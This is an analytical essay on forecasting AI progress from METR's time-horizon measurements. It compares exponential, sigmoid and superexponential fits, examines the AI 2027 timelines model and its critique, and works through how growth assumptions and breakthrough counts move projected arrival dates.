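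A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, which METR had treated as exactly known, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

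But a bend shows up first in the newest models, so errors that mainly affect those models matter most. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The largest reductions were the same size as the gap in the example above, where a curve at its inflection point fell 20% below the fitted line.

METR's review of its methods found several other choices that affect the longest horizons most. Other reasonable ways of relating success to task length lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Errors in estimated task lengths may have inflated the longest horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction. Leaving out public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few machine learning tasks on which it did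 very well. The results mostly stay inside the published intervals, but corrections like these could easily create or hide the start of a bend.

ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that would need more of METR's data to test. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

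### METR's comparison of curves

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola to the time horizons of frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while the other two fitted poorly. We can see why by drawing each curve through the first and last models in their data, GPT-2 (two seconds in February 2019) and o3 (110 minutes in April 2025). The table shows the horizon each curve then gives for the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023.

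| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | GPT-4's horizon |
|---|---|
| Linear | 73 minutes |
| Exponential | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 6 seconds |
| METR's estimate on its original tasks | 5.4 minutes |

The hyperbola also reaches infinity less than a day after o3's release, so the data rule out a simple hyperbola. They are still consistent with gentler superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes, say, 5% less time than the one before.

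Kwa and colleagues considered a gentler superexponential and a logistic but didn't rely on either. They had only 12 frontier models, and the exponential already fitted well with two adjustable constants, so a third would probably have fitted the noise. An exponential is a special case of their superexponential formula and closely matches the early part of a logistic. Their comparison supported using the exponential as a default, but it couldn't show that growth would stay exponential.

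### The sigmoid fit of February 2026

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted a single logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. The curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

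The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, so we can work out roughly where this curve levels off. METR's estimate for o3, released seven weeks before 6 June, was 94 minutes in the revised version of the original data. Its estimate for Grok 4, released a month after that date, was 109 minutes. Doubling these estimates puts the ceiling between three and four hours.

The large difference in squared error comes mainly from measuring errors in raw minutes, which gives almost all the weight to the latest models. If a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 10%, the squared error is about 300. If it puts GPT-2's horizon at 20 seconds instead of two, a tenfold miss, the squared error is only 0.09.

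A curve can therefore be very wrong about the early models with almost no increase in its squared error in minutes. One example is a logistic with a ceiling of 210 minutes that reaches half that ceiling on 6 June 2025 and passes through METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In February 2019, this curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of about six millionths of a second, which is too low by a factor of roughly 300,000 but adds almost nothing to the squared error.

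Fitting on a logarithmic scale gives a tenfold error the same weight for every model. A logistic curve therefore has to fit GPT-2 and GPT-4 along with the latest models, which pulls its early doubling time towards seven months. After that, it can only bend below a straight line. The data available in 2025 bent upward, if at all. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend line by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

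Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their error figures are not a fair comparison, because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. They also note that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that a curve with a ceiling could match the recent data closely, but their error figures gave no good reason to prefer such a curve to an exponential.

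The curve had the merit of being specific enough to fail quickly. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, above the fitted ceiling, in December 2025, but this wasn't decisive because the interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart later in February. After the March correction, the model's estimate was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Mythos Preview followed in May at 16 hours or more, with a lower bound of 8.5 hours.

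METR had changed its tasks in between, which could account for part of the increase. The largest upward revision for any model was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the fitted ceiling by 55% brings it to at most 5.6 hours, still well below the lower bound for Mythos Preview.

Ge and colleagues' main model, which multiplies a sigmoid for base models by one for reasoning, put the inflection point for reasoning later, in June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. With a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to about six hours by July. Mythos Preview had passed that level in May, so both forecasts were too low before they were due to separate. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in the summer.

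These results refute a ceiling of three or four hours, but they provide little evidence for or against a higher one. If the current wave has a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a horizon of 16 hours is only 1.6% below the matching exponential. With a ceiling of 100 hours, it is 16% below, a smaller gap than several of the corrections METR has considered.

### How much faster the trend has become

The original estimate of seven months is an average over the years since 2019. Recent models have improved faster, but how much faster depends partly on the tasks used to test them. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times for both suites.

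| Task suite | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| January 2026 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 match partly because METR reused the old estimates for the three earliest models, which it hadn't tested on the new suite. For models since 2023, the new suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models hadn't changed, so most of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. METR thought the new suite was better overall, but its mix of task difficulty was probably slightly different. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the other lengths were estimates.

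Still, both suites give a shorter doubling time after 2023, and Kinniment and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 months is also well below the original one. It seems very likely that growth sped up. Part of the change may come from the scale itself, since Fithian found that the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which frontier models crossed in 2023 and 2024, was unusually easy for AI.

One explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is that a new wave began when companies started using reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row. Kwa and colleagues thought this training could explain the speedup, and that more of it was likely to keep growth above its earlier pace. They also considered that the gain might happen only once, in which case growth would slow again unless another wave began.

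The other explanation is that superexponential growth has started because AI speeds up AI research. This seems unlikely for 2024, when the best models had horizons of about 40 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research only once horizons reached tens of hours. There is stronger evidence that this explains the speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025, most of which METR attributed to AI. Cotra expects the effect to compound as better AI speeds up researchers further. So the trend may have sped up twice, first because of a new training method and later because AI began to contribute to the research.

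The time horizons don't yet show that the doubling time is still shrinking. Kinniment and colleagues' 110 days is longer than the 89 days on the January suite, though the tasks differ and the comparison is rough. Naam also points to data from real research work inside OpenAI, where the length of task that its AI could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, but forecasters who care about real research should give these data weight, because a benchmark can keep rising while progress on untidy work lags behind.

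An early superexponential is about as hard to recognise as an early sigmoid. Suppose one forecaster expects the doubling time to stay at 3.6 months, while another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the last. After a year, the second forecast is only 43% higher, which is well within the error for a single model. After two years, it is more than ten times as high. The two forecasts would then be easy to tell apart, but the second would reach infinity only a year later.

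Even an infinite time horizon wouldn't prove that foom had happened. Kwa and colleagues point out that if an AI can complete tasks of any length with the required probability, its horizon is infinite by definition. It needn't be better than human experts at those tasks. If AI ever reaches that level, the horizon curve must therefore turn sharply upward beforehand, even if people did all the research.

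### Plateaus that came and plateaus that didn't

Forecasters have called many plateaus too early. In 2009, the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. For years, the agency's main scenarios showed yearly installations staying roughly flat, while actual installations kept rising. The agency says these scenarios show the consequences of existing policies, but many readers treated them as forecasts. The scenarios left out a feedback loop in which more production made panels cheaper, which increased demand and led to more production.

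A falling quantity can also level off, on an upside-down S-curve. The United Nations repeatedly predicted this too early for South Korea's birth rate. Its central projections had the rate levelling off and then recovering, because its method assumed that very low rates would drift back towards a higher long-run average. Instead, the rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. It rose to 0.75 in 2024, so it may eventually plateau, but far below the level the UN first expected.

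People who distrust talk of plateaus often cite these cases, but the opposite mistake is just as easy to find. In the early 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000. The actual figure was about 350. Utilities cancelled many reactors as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had planned for. Experts were also wrong about solar power by a factor of about ten, but their forecasts were too low.

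Computer chips are a sharper example because their clock speeds plateaued abruptly after decades of fast growth. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 300 megahertz in 1997 to 3.8 gigahertz by late 2004, doubling about every two years. At that pace, they would have been about a thousand times faster by 2024. Instead, the fastest that year reached 6.2 gigahertz for short bursts, an increase of 63% in twenty years. Chips kept improving in other ways, such as by adding processor cores, so a forecaster using a different measure would have seen growth continue.

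We can't estimate how often trends end from these examples, because people remember dramatic mistakes and forget the forecasts that were roughly right. For a fair sample, someone would have to choose the trends before anyone knew how they turned out. The examples are more useful for studying what experts could have known at the time.

### Evidence from outside the trend

Engineers had a physical reason to expect clock speeds to stop rising. A processor gives off more heat when it runs faster. For decades, manufacturers had compensated by lowering the voltage each time they made transistors smaller. Once they could no longer lower it much without making the transistors leak current, higher speeds made chips too hot. In 2004, this was much better evidence of a plateau than the speeds themselves, which had looked exponential almost until they stopped rising.

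Nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI. People complete tasks that take years, so human ability doesn't set a ceiling on time horizons at a week or a month. But this doesn't show that today's methods can match people.

The inputs to AI progress are a better place to look for a bend. Kwa and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025, doubling every six to ten months. They doubted that companies could sustain that pace for another five years, and expected the limits to slow the time horizon trend somewhat. Better algorithms could partly offset the slowdown. A forecaster who knows how much of the progress depends on computing power, and when its growth will slow, can estimate the date of the bend before it appears in the data.

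Reinforcement learning has its own version of this limit. If, for example, it starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold, it would take up all of that compute in less than four years. From then on, it could grow no faster than the total. Any method that starts small can grow unusually fast until it takes up most of the budget. If this explains the faster trend since 2024, growth in time horizons should slow when reinforcement learning's share of compute stops rising, even if the method still works.

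A slowdown in the growth of computing power would also help to tell a series of waves from foom. If AI progress slows too, then much of it depended on computing power, and research by AI couldn't make up the difference. If progress stays just as fast or speeds up, a new wave may have started, or AI may be making up for the missing computing power with better research. To tell which, forecasters would need to know whether people or AI produced the improvements. Companies can find out by comparing teams that use their latest models with teams that don't, and outsiders could ask to see the results.

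## Why small changes in assumptions move the date so far

METR's measurements are consistent with time horizons that keep doubling at a steady pace, and also with growth that is about to speed up or slow down. A forecaster has to choose between these possibilities or give each some weight, and a modest change in that choice can move the arrival date by years. This is because the date is a nonlinear function of the growth assumptions, which also means that errors in one direction move the date more than errors of the same size in the other.

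Travel times have the same property. A 120-kilometre drive takes two hours at 60 km/h. Driving 20 km/h faster saves half an hour, but driving 20 km/h slower adds an hour.

### Dividing by the growth rate

If the capability measure starts at *x*₀ and grows at a constant rate *g*, then *x* = *x*₀ · e^(*gt*). Setting *x* equal to the threshold *X* and solving for *t* gives the time to the threshold:

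*t* = ln(*X*/*x*₀)/*g*

If the horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates, it will reach a threshold of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in roughly 28 months. That is a 125-fold increase, or just under seven doublings.

The present level and the threshold are inside the logarithm, so errors in them affect the date much less. If the true horizon is half the estimate, the date moves later by one doubling time, or four months. METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the best models' horizons by 10% to 15%, which delays the date by less than a month. A 60% cut, which METR couldn't rule out, would delay it by only about five months.

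Choosing the wrong kind of task moves the date further. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons double every four months, AI would reach the same threshold on those tasks 21 to 27 months later. METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software tasks.

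The growth rate has a different effect because the formula divides by it. The table keeps the 16-hour start and the 2,000-hour threshold.

| Doublings per year | Doubling time | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 84 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 42 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 28 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 21 months |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 17 months |

Raising the assumed rate from three doublings a year to five moves the date 11 months earlier, while lowering it from three to one moves the date 56 months later. Symmetric uncertainty about the rate therefore gives a distribution of dates with a longer tail on the late side.

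Suppose all five rates are equally likely. The average rate is three doublings a year, which gives 28 months, but the average of the five times is 38 months. Unless the rate is certain, the average date is later than the date at the average rate. This follows from Jensen's inequality.

The median is more stable. A faster rate always means an earlier date, so the median rate gives the median date, which in this example is still 28 months. If we add a sixth possibility, in which the horizon doubles only once a decade, the median rises to 35 months and the average to more than 14 years. One unlikely but very slow case can make an average date almost meaningless, which is a good reason to report percentiles.

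The skew depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. Someone who thinks doubling times of two, four and six months are equally likely gets dates 14, 28 and 42 months away, with no skew. METR's uncertainty lies between these two cases. For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Each end differs from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.23. That interval puts the 2,000-hour threshold 24 to 37 months away, with a central estimate of 30 months.

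The choice of period changes the wait more than the interval does. The wait is 20 months with the 89-day doubling time METR found for models since 2024, and 45 months with the 196-day figure the same chart gives for the whole period since 2019.

### Doublings that get shorter or longer

So far the doubling time has stayed constant. The next table starts from 16 hours again, and the first doubling takes four months in every row. The second threshold, 200,000 hours, is about a century of full-time work for one person.

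| Time for each doubling | To 2,000 hours | To 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 21 months | 30 months |
| Always the same | 28 months | 54 months |
| 10% more than the last | 38 months | 106 months |

The paths reach the lower threshold within a year and a half of each other, but the slowest takes more than six years longer than the fastest to reach the higher one. The difference between the paths compounds with every doubling, so it changes the date for a distant threshold much more than the date for a near one.

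The paths are hard to tell apart early on, because the horizon reaches 64 hours after 7.6 months on the fastest path and 8.4 months on the slowest.

In the earlier formula for software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, these small changes give returns parameters of about 1.18 and 0.88, which fall on either side of the boundary at *r* = 1. Both are well inside Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2.

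If each doubling takes a fraction *d* of the time of the last, and the first takes *T*, then *n* doublings take

*t* = *T* + *Td* + *Td*² + … + *Td*^(*n* − 1)

Multiplying both sides by *d* and subtracting the result removes all the terms except the first and the last. This leaves

*t* = *T*(1 − *d*^*n*)/(1 − *d*)

When *d* is below 1, *d*^*n* shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows, so the total time never exceeds *T*/(1 − *d*). With *T* = 4 months and *d* = 0.9, all the doublings finish within 40 months, however many there are.

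Once the threshold is high enough, raising it further hardly changes the arrival date. On the fast path, the horizon after *t* months is 16 · (1 − *t*/40)^(−6.6) hours, which becomes infinite at 40 months. It reaches 200,000 hours after 30 months and 20 million hours, or ten thousand years of work, after 35.

The limit also involves an inverse, because it equals *T* divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. If the fraction is 15%, the limit is 27 months. At 10% it is 40 months, at 5% it is 80 months, and at zero there is no limit.

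Even when each doubling takes longer than the last, the horizon eventually passes any threshold. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon grows roughly as the seventh power of time in the long run.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

A shrinking series of this kind strongly influenced a widely read forecast, the timelines model published with AI 2027 in April 2025. The model predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success, starting at 15 minutes with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave 45% weight to growth in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slowed down.

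With those numbers, the limit is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Almost half the model's weight was therefore on a curve that reached infinity by January 2029, before the model had made any allowance for AI speeding up research. (The model measured progress in effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, but at a steady pace this works out the same as calendar time.)

The pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out that this limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* notes that one would expect a different prediction if today's AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. With a threshold of ten years of work, the lower start delays the date by more than 13 years if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but by eight months in the shrinking series.

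The threshold had little effect either. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland put it at ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks, a factor of 80 apart. Their dates are less than eight months apart when each doubling takes less time than the last, but would be more than two years apart if every doubling took the same time.

The modellers replied that the doubling time depends on the level of capability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. A less capable AI would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so on this reading the starting horizon matters a great deal. In their example, the doubling time is five months at a horizon of 15 minutes, and the horizon is then lowered to one millisecond. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time at one millisecond would be about 40 months, and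 climbing back to 15 minutes would take 29 years.

This answers the nanosecond example, but the forecast is still just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. Many of METR's errors shift every model's horizon without changing the doubling time. With a four-month first doubling and a threshold of 200,000 hours, a twofold error of this kind moves the fast path's date by about one month. The date depends mostly on the first doubling time and the 10%, and the 10% was a judgement.

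The modellers expected doublings to get shorter for two reasons. One was that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon. The other was that long tasks rely on the same general skills, such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and noticing mistakes. An AI that gets better at these skills improves at many long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge. Titotal doubted this, because today's AI learns from tutorials and worked examples, and there are far more of these for short tasks than for year-long ones.

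Lifland later checked the 10% against his own experience of coding. He estimated how much easier some doublings were than others before calculating the *d* his estimates implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7. If the first doubling takes four months, the limit is 57 months with a *d* of 0.93 and 13 months with a *d* of 0.7. Lifland didn't consider this strong evidence, and the next model used a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly.

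The shape of the curve can't be determined from past data alone. Titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable constants, and they fitted almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon before 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030. The modellers agreed that many different curves fit the data.

Titotal also found that the model implied that AI research was implausibly slow in earlier years, which led the modellers to a mistake in their code. They had assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, in Lifland's estimate, 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrived. When half the progress between those points had been made, the code used a multiplier of 3.06, the geometric mean of the two numbers. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the amounts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives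 1.87. Correcting this moved the median date by nine months, although the starting and final multipliers stayed the same.

The changes affected the late dates most. In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's original 80% interval for this version of the model ran from 2025 to 2039. After an update in May 2025, it ran from 2026 to 2052. The early end moved by one year, the median by two, and the late end by 13.

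The modellers now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%, even though their later models predict later dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full coding automation by three to five years, mainly because it better modelled how AI speeds up research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added methods based on coding speed and revenue, partly because disagreement about the shape of the time horizon trend led to such different predictions.

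### An uneven scale

Some doublings can also be harder than others because of the scale, even if AI improves steadily. In an October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Fithian found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's original method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. The reanalysis instead fitted a flexible curve, which can only rise or stay level, to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, so a small improvement could let a model handle tasks across most of that range.

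Fithian tested the curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting results on the others. Two versions of the flexible method were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures, although some differences were small compared with their margins of error. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same answers, so the flat stretch affects estimates of the speed of past progress more than estimates of today's horizons.

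The reanalysis also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight trend may therefore describe a steady rise in ability better than it describes the length of tasks AI can do. A forecaster who extends the ability trend still has to convert the result into hours to say when AI will handle a year-long task.

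Nobody can make that conversion reliably, because METR's tasks in the reanalysis end at about 30 hours. The curve may have another flat stretch beyond that, or a steep one. Suppose ability keeps rising at the pace that now doubles the horizon every four months. The horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 28 months if each doubling beyond 32 hours needs the same increase in ability as before, in 16 months if each needs half as much, and in 40 months if each needs 50% more. The date can therefore move by a year in either direction without any change in how fast AI improves.

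### How a horizon can become infinite

The scale has another peculiarity, which makes an infinite horizon possible. METR's original method describes an AI's chance of success *p* on tasks that take people a time *t* with the formula

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂ *t*

Here *α* reflects how well the AI does on very short tasks, and *β* is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). The horizon becomes infinite if *β* falls to zero while *α* stays positive.

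With *t* in minutes, *α* = 5.94 and *β* = 0.6 give a horizon of 16 hours and a 99.7% chance of success on one-minute tasks. Suppose *α* stays the same and *β* falls by 0.1 a year. The horizon is 63 hours after one year, about 500 hours after two and about 15,000 after three. After six years it is infinite, because the AI succeeds on 99.7% of tasks of any length. Over those six years, its success rate on any given task rises smoothly and never exceeds 99.7%.

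The data so far show little sign of this. Fithian compared METR's original formula, in which each AI has its own *β*, with a version in which all AIs share one. The shared version predicted results on new tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. This doesn't prove that *β* is constant, since estimating a separate value for every AI also adds noise. But if *β* stays constant, the 50% horizon can become infinite only if *α* does.

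AI 2027 treats an infinite horizon as possible because METR defines a task's length by how long people take. If length measured a task's intrinsic difficulty instead, there would always be a task too hard for even a very capable AI.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* supports this with a thought experiment about a human programmer who runs a hundred times as fast. The programmer could make a hundred attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, and the programmer can recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, which is above the 80% the AI 2027 model required.

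The argument is weakest in assuming that attempts are independent, since a programmer who lacks a crucial idea may fail a hundred times for the same reason. The chance that a single attempt succeeds might also keep falling as tasks get longer, and once it drops below about 1.6%, a hundred attempts no longer give an 80% chance of at least one success. The horizon would then be extremely long but finite, which the modellers consider less likely but don't dismiss.

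Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, the argument doesn't establish when doublings start to get shorter. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until it reaches 160 hours, about a working month, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It then reaches 200,000 hours after 40 months, compared with 30 months if the doublings start shrinking immediately and 54 if they never do. So even if the argument is right, the date can vary by two years depending on when the shrinking starts.

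### Thresholds near a ceiling

With a sigmoid, the date is most sensitive when the threshold is close to the ceiling. Solving the logistic formula for the time from the present level *x*₀ to a threshold *X* gives

*t* = (1/*k*) · [ln(*X*/*x*₀) + ln((*L* − *x*₀)/(*L* − *X*))]

where *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the early growth rate. The first logarithm gives the time an exponential would take. The second gives the delay caused by the ceiling, and it grows without limit as *X* approaches *L*. The table uses a 16-hour horizon, an early doubling time of four months and a threshold of 2,000 hours.

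| Ceiling | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 20,000 hours | 28 months |
| 4,000 hours | 32 months |
| 2,200 hours | 42 months |
| 2,020 hours | 54 months |
| 1,980 hours | Never |

Lowering the ceiling from 20,000 hours to 4,000, a factor of five, delays the milestone by less than four months. But lowering it from 2,020 to 1,980, a change of 2%, means the milestone never arrives instead of arriving in four and a half years. An error in the threshold has the same effect. A forecaster who defines a working year as 1,900 hours would expect the milestone to arrive even with the lowest ceiling in the table.

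We can't tell these cases apart with today's measurements, because even under the lowest of these ceilings, a 16-hour horizon would be less than 1% below the matching exponential.

In the stacked sigmoid model, "never" applies only to the current wave. If that wave's ceiling is 1,980 hours and the next wave starts in ten years, the milestone is at least ten years away, even though the current wave comes within 1% of it.

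## Arrival-date distributions under each model

Under foom, nearly all the uncertainty about an arrival date is about when the trigger comes, because later milestones follow soon afterwards. Under stacked sigmoids, the time to arrival is the sum of several waits, one for each wave still needed, and any of them could be long.

### The trigger and the milestones after it

The uncertainty in the trigger date depends on what the trigger is. Suppose AI takes over its own improvement once its time horizon passes a certain level, and the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours. A forecaster who can only place that level between 160 and 200,000 hours can still place the trigger between 13 and 54 months away. But if the trigger needs a discovery nobody has made yet, the time horizon chart doesn't show how near that discovery is.

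In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey takes this second possibility seriously and borrows an idea from the physicist Didier Sornette, who argued that the largest events in many systems, such as financial crashes, have a different cause from the smaller ones. If the trigger is an event of this kind, extending the current trend can't predict its date. Runchey suggests watching for the conditions that would make such an event possible. For foom, an obvious condition to watch is the share of AI research that AI does.

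In the simplest model, a discovery has the same chance of arriving each day until it arrives. If the mean wait is six years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−*t*/6). The median wait is then 4.2 years, the 10th percentile is 0.6 years and the 90th percentile is 13.8 years.

Six years is only an example, because the historical average depends heavily on the starting point. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models. The average gap between them is just under five years counting from deep learning in 2010, but 14 years counting from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967.

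The next table compares arrival times for three successive milestones. In both models, the mean wait for the first is six years. Under foom, the first milestone is the trigger, the second comes six months later and the third three months after that. Under stacked sigmoids, each milestone needs a new wave, and the mean wait for each wave is six years. Each cell gives the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile in years from now.

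| Milestone | Foom | Stacked sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 4.2, 13.8 | 0.6, 4.2, 13.8 |
| Second | 1.1, 4.7, 14.3 | 3.2, 10.1, 23.3 |
| Third | 1.4, 4.9, 14.6 | 6.6, 16.0, 31.9 |

Under foom, the milestone dates are as uncertain as the date of the trigger, but they are almost perfectly correlated. If the first milestone comes in 2040, the third comes nine months later. Under stacked sigmoids, most of the uncertainty about the later dates remains after the first milestone arrives. The chance that the other two both follow within two years is less than 5%, and the 80% interval for the third runs from 3 to 23 years after the first.

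The first milestone is a useful warning of the third under stacked sigmoids, but under foom it comes too late for most preparations, so a plan to wait for a warning depends on which model is right. A forecaster who thinks self-improvement may stall after the trigger has to give some weight to both models' arrival dates.

### How many breakthroughs are still needed?

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate of one every six years, the chance of at least three within *t* years is

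1 − e^(−*x*) · (1 + *x* + *x*²/2), where *x* = *t*/6

The three terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one and two breakthroughs. The table gives the results in years for several views of how many breakthroughs a milestone needs.

| Breakthroughs needed | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 4.2 | 13.8 |
| Three | 6.6 | 16.0 | 31.9 |
| One or three, equally likely | 1.3 | 9.4 | 26.3 |
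| One to five, all equally likely | 3.0 | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| One to five, plus a 10% chance of a permanent plateau | 3.3 | 17.4 | Never |

The third row could describe someone who gives equal weight to foom, in which one breakthrough sets off everything else, and to a stack that needs three breakthroughs. Their median is 9.4 years, but the chance of arrival by then is 79% under foom and 21% under the stack.

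The 10th percentile of this mixture depends almost entirely on the faster model. The slower model needs three breakthroughs, which have practically no chance of arriving within 1.3 years, so a 10% chance overall means a 20% chance under the faster model, which needs only one. Someone who only cares about the next two years can therefore ignore most of the slower model's details and focus on how much weight to give the faster one.

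In the fourth row, the number of waves needed is uncertain but still averages three. This uncertainty mostly widens the distribution. Compared with needing exactly three waves, the median moves by only seven months, but the 10th percentile falls by more than half and the 90th rises by four and a half years.

A permanent plateau, by contrast, hardly moves the early dates. The 10th percentile becomes four months later and the median two years later, but there is no longer a 90th percentile, because the total chance of arrival stays just below 90%. In general, if the chance of no arrival is *q*, the new median is the date by which the old distribution had reached 0.5/(1 − *q*), which is 56% in this case.

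The 10% here applies once, to the whole future. If each wave instead has a 10% chance of being the last, as the jets of the 1970s were, a milestone that needs exactly three more waves has a 27% chance of never arriving, and its median arrival time rises from 16 years to 21.

People can disagree widely about how many insights human-level AI still requires. Epoch AI reviewed a model that counts insights at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s, and assumes they arrive at a steady pace. The model's 10th percentile for human-level AI was 2060, but its median was later than the year 3000 because it assigned a substantial probability to a very large number of missing insights. Epoch AI's staff gave the model only 3% of their total weight.

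### What if the waits aren't independent?

The calculation assumes that the average rate of breakthroughs is known and constant, and that the waits between them are independent. Each assumption can fail, and the table shows the effect on a milestone that needs three breakthroughs.

| Assumption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, mean wait of 6 years | 6.6 | 16.0 | 31.9 |
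| The rate rises by 10% a year | 5.1 | 9.7 | 14.7 |
| Each mean wait is half the last (6, 3 and 1.5 years) | 3.5 | 8.9 | 19.5 |
| The mean wait is either 3 or 12 years, equally likely | 4.5 | 14.9 | 51 |

The rate could rise because more people work on AI each year, or stay constant if new ideas also get harder to find. Astral Codex Ten suggests that these effects have usually cancelled out, but that progress will now be faster because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually quickly and AI will soon add to it. A rising rate affects late dates most, because the extra researchers have more time to make a difference.

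In the third row, each breakthrough helps AI find the next, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the first wait, as in the foom model. If the later waits shrink to nothing, the arrival date has the same distribution as the trigger date. The AI Futures Project points out that in several models, including one of Davidson's, automating AI research already shortens the time remaining. Forecasters who use a constant rate for breakthroughs far in the future are therefore assuming that AI won't help much to find them.

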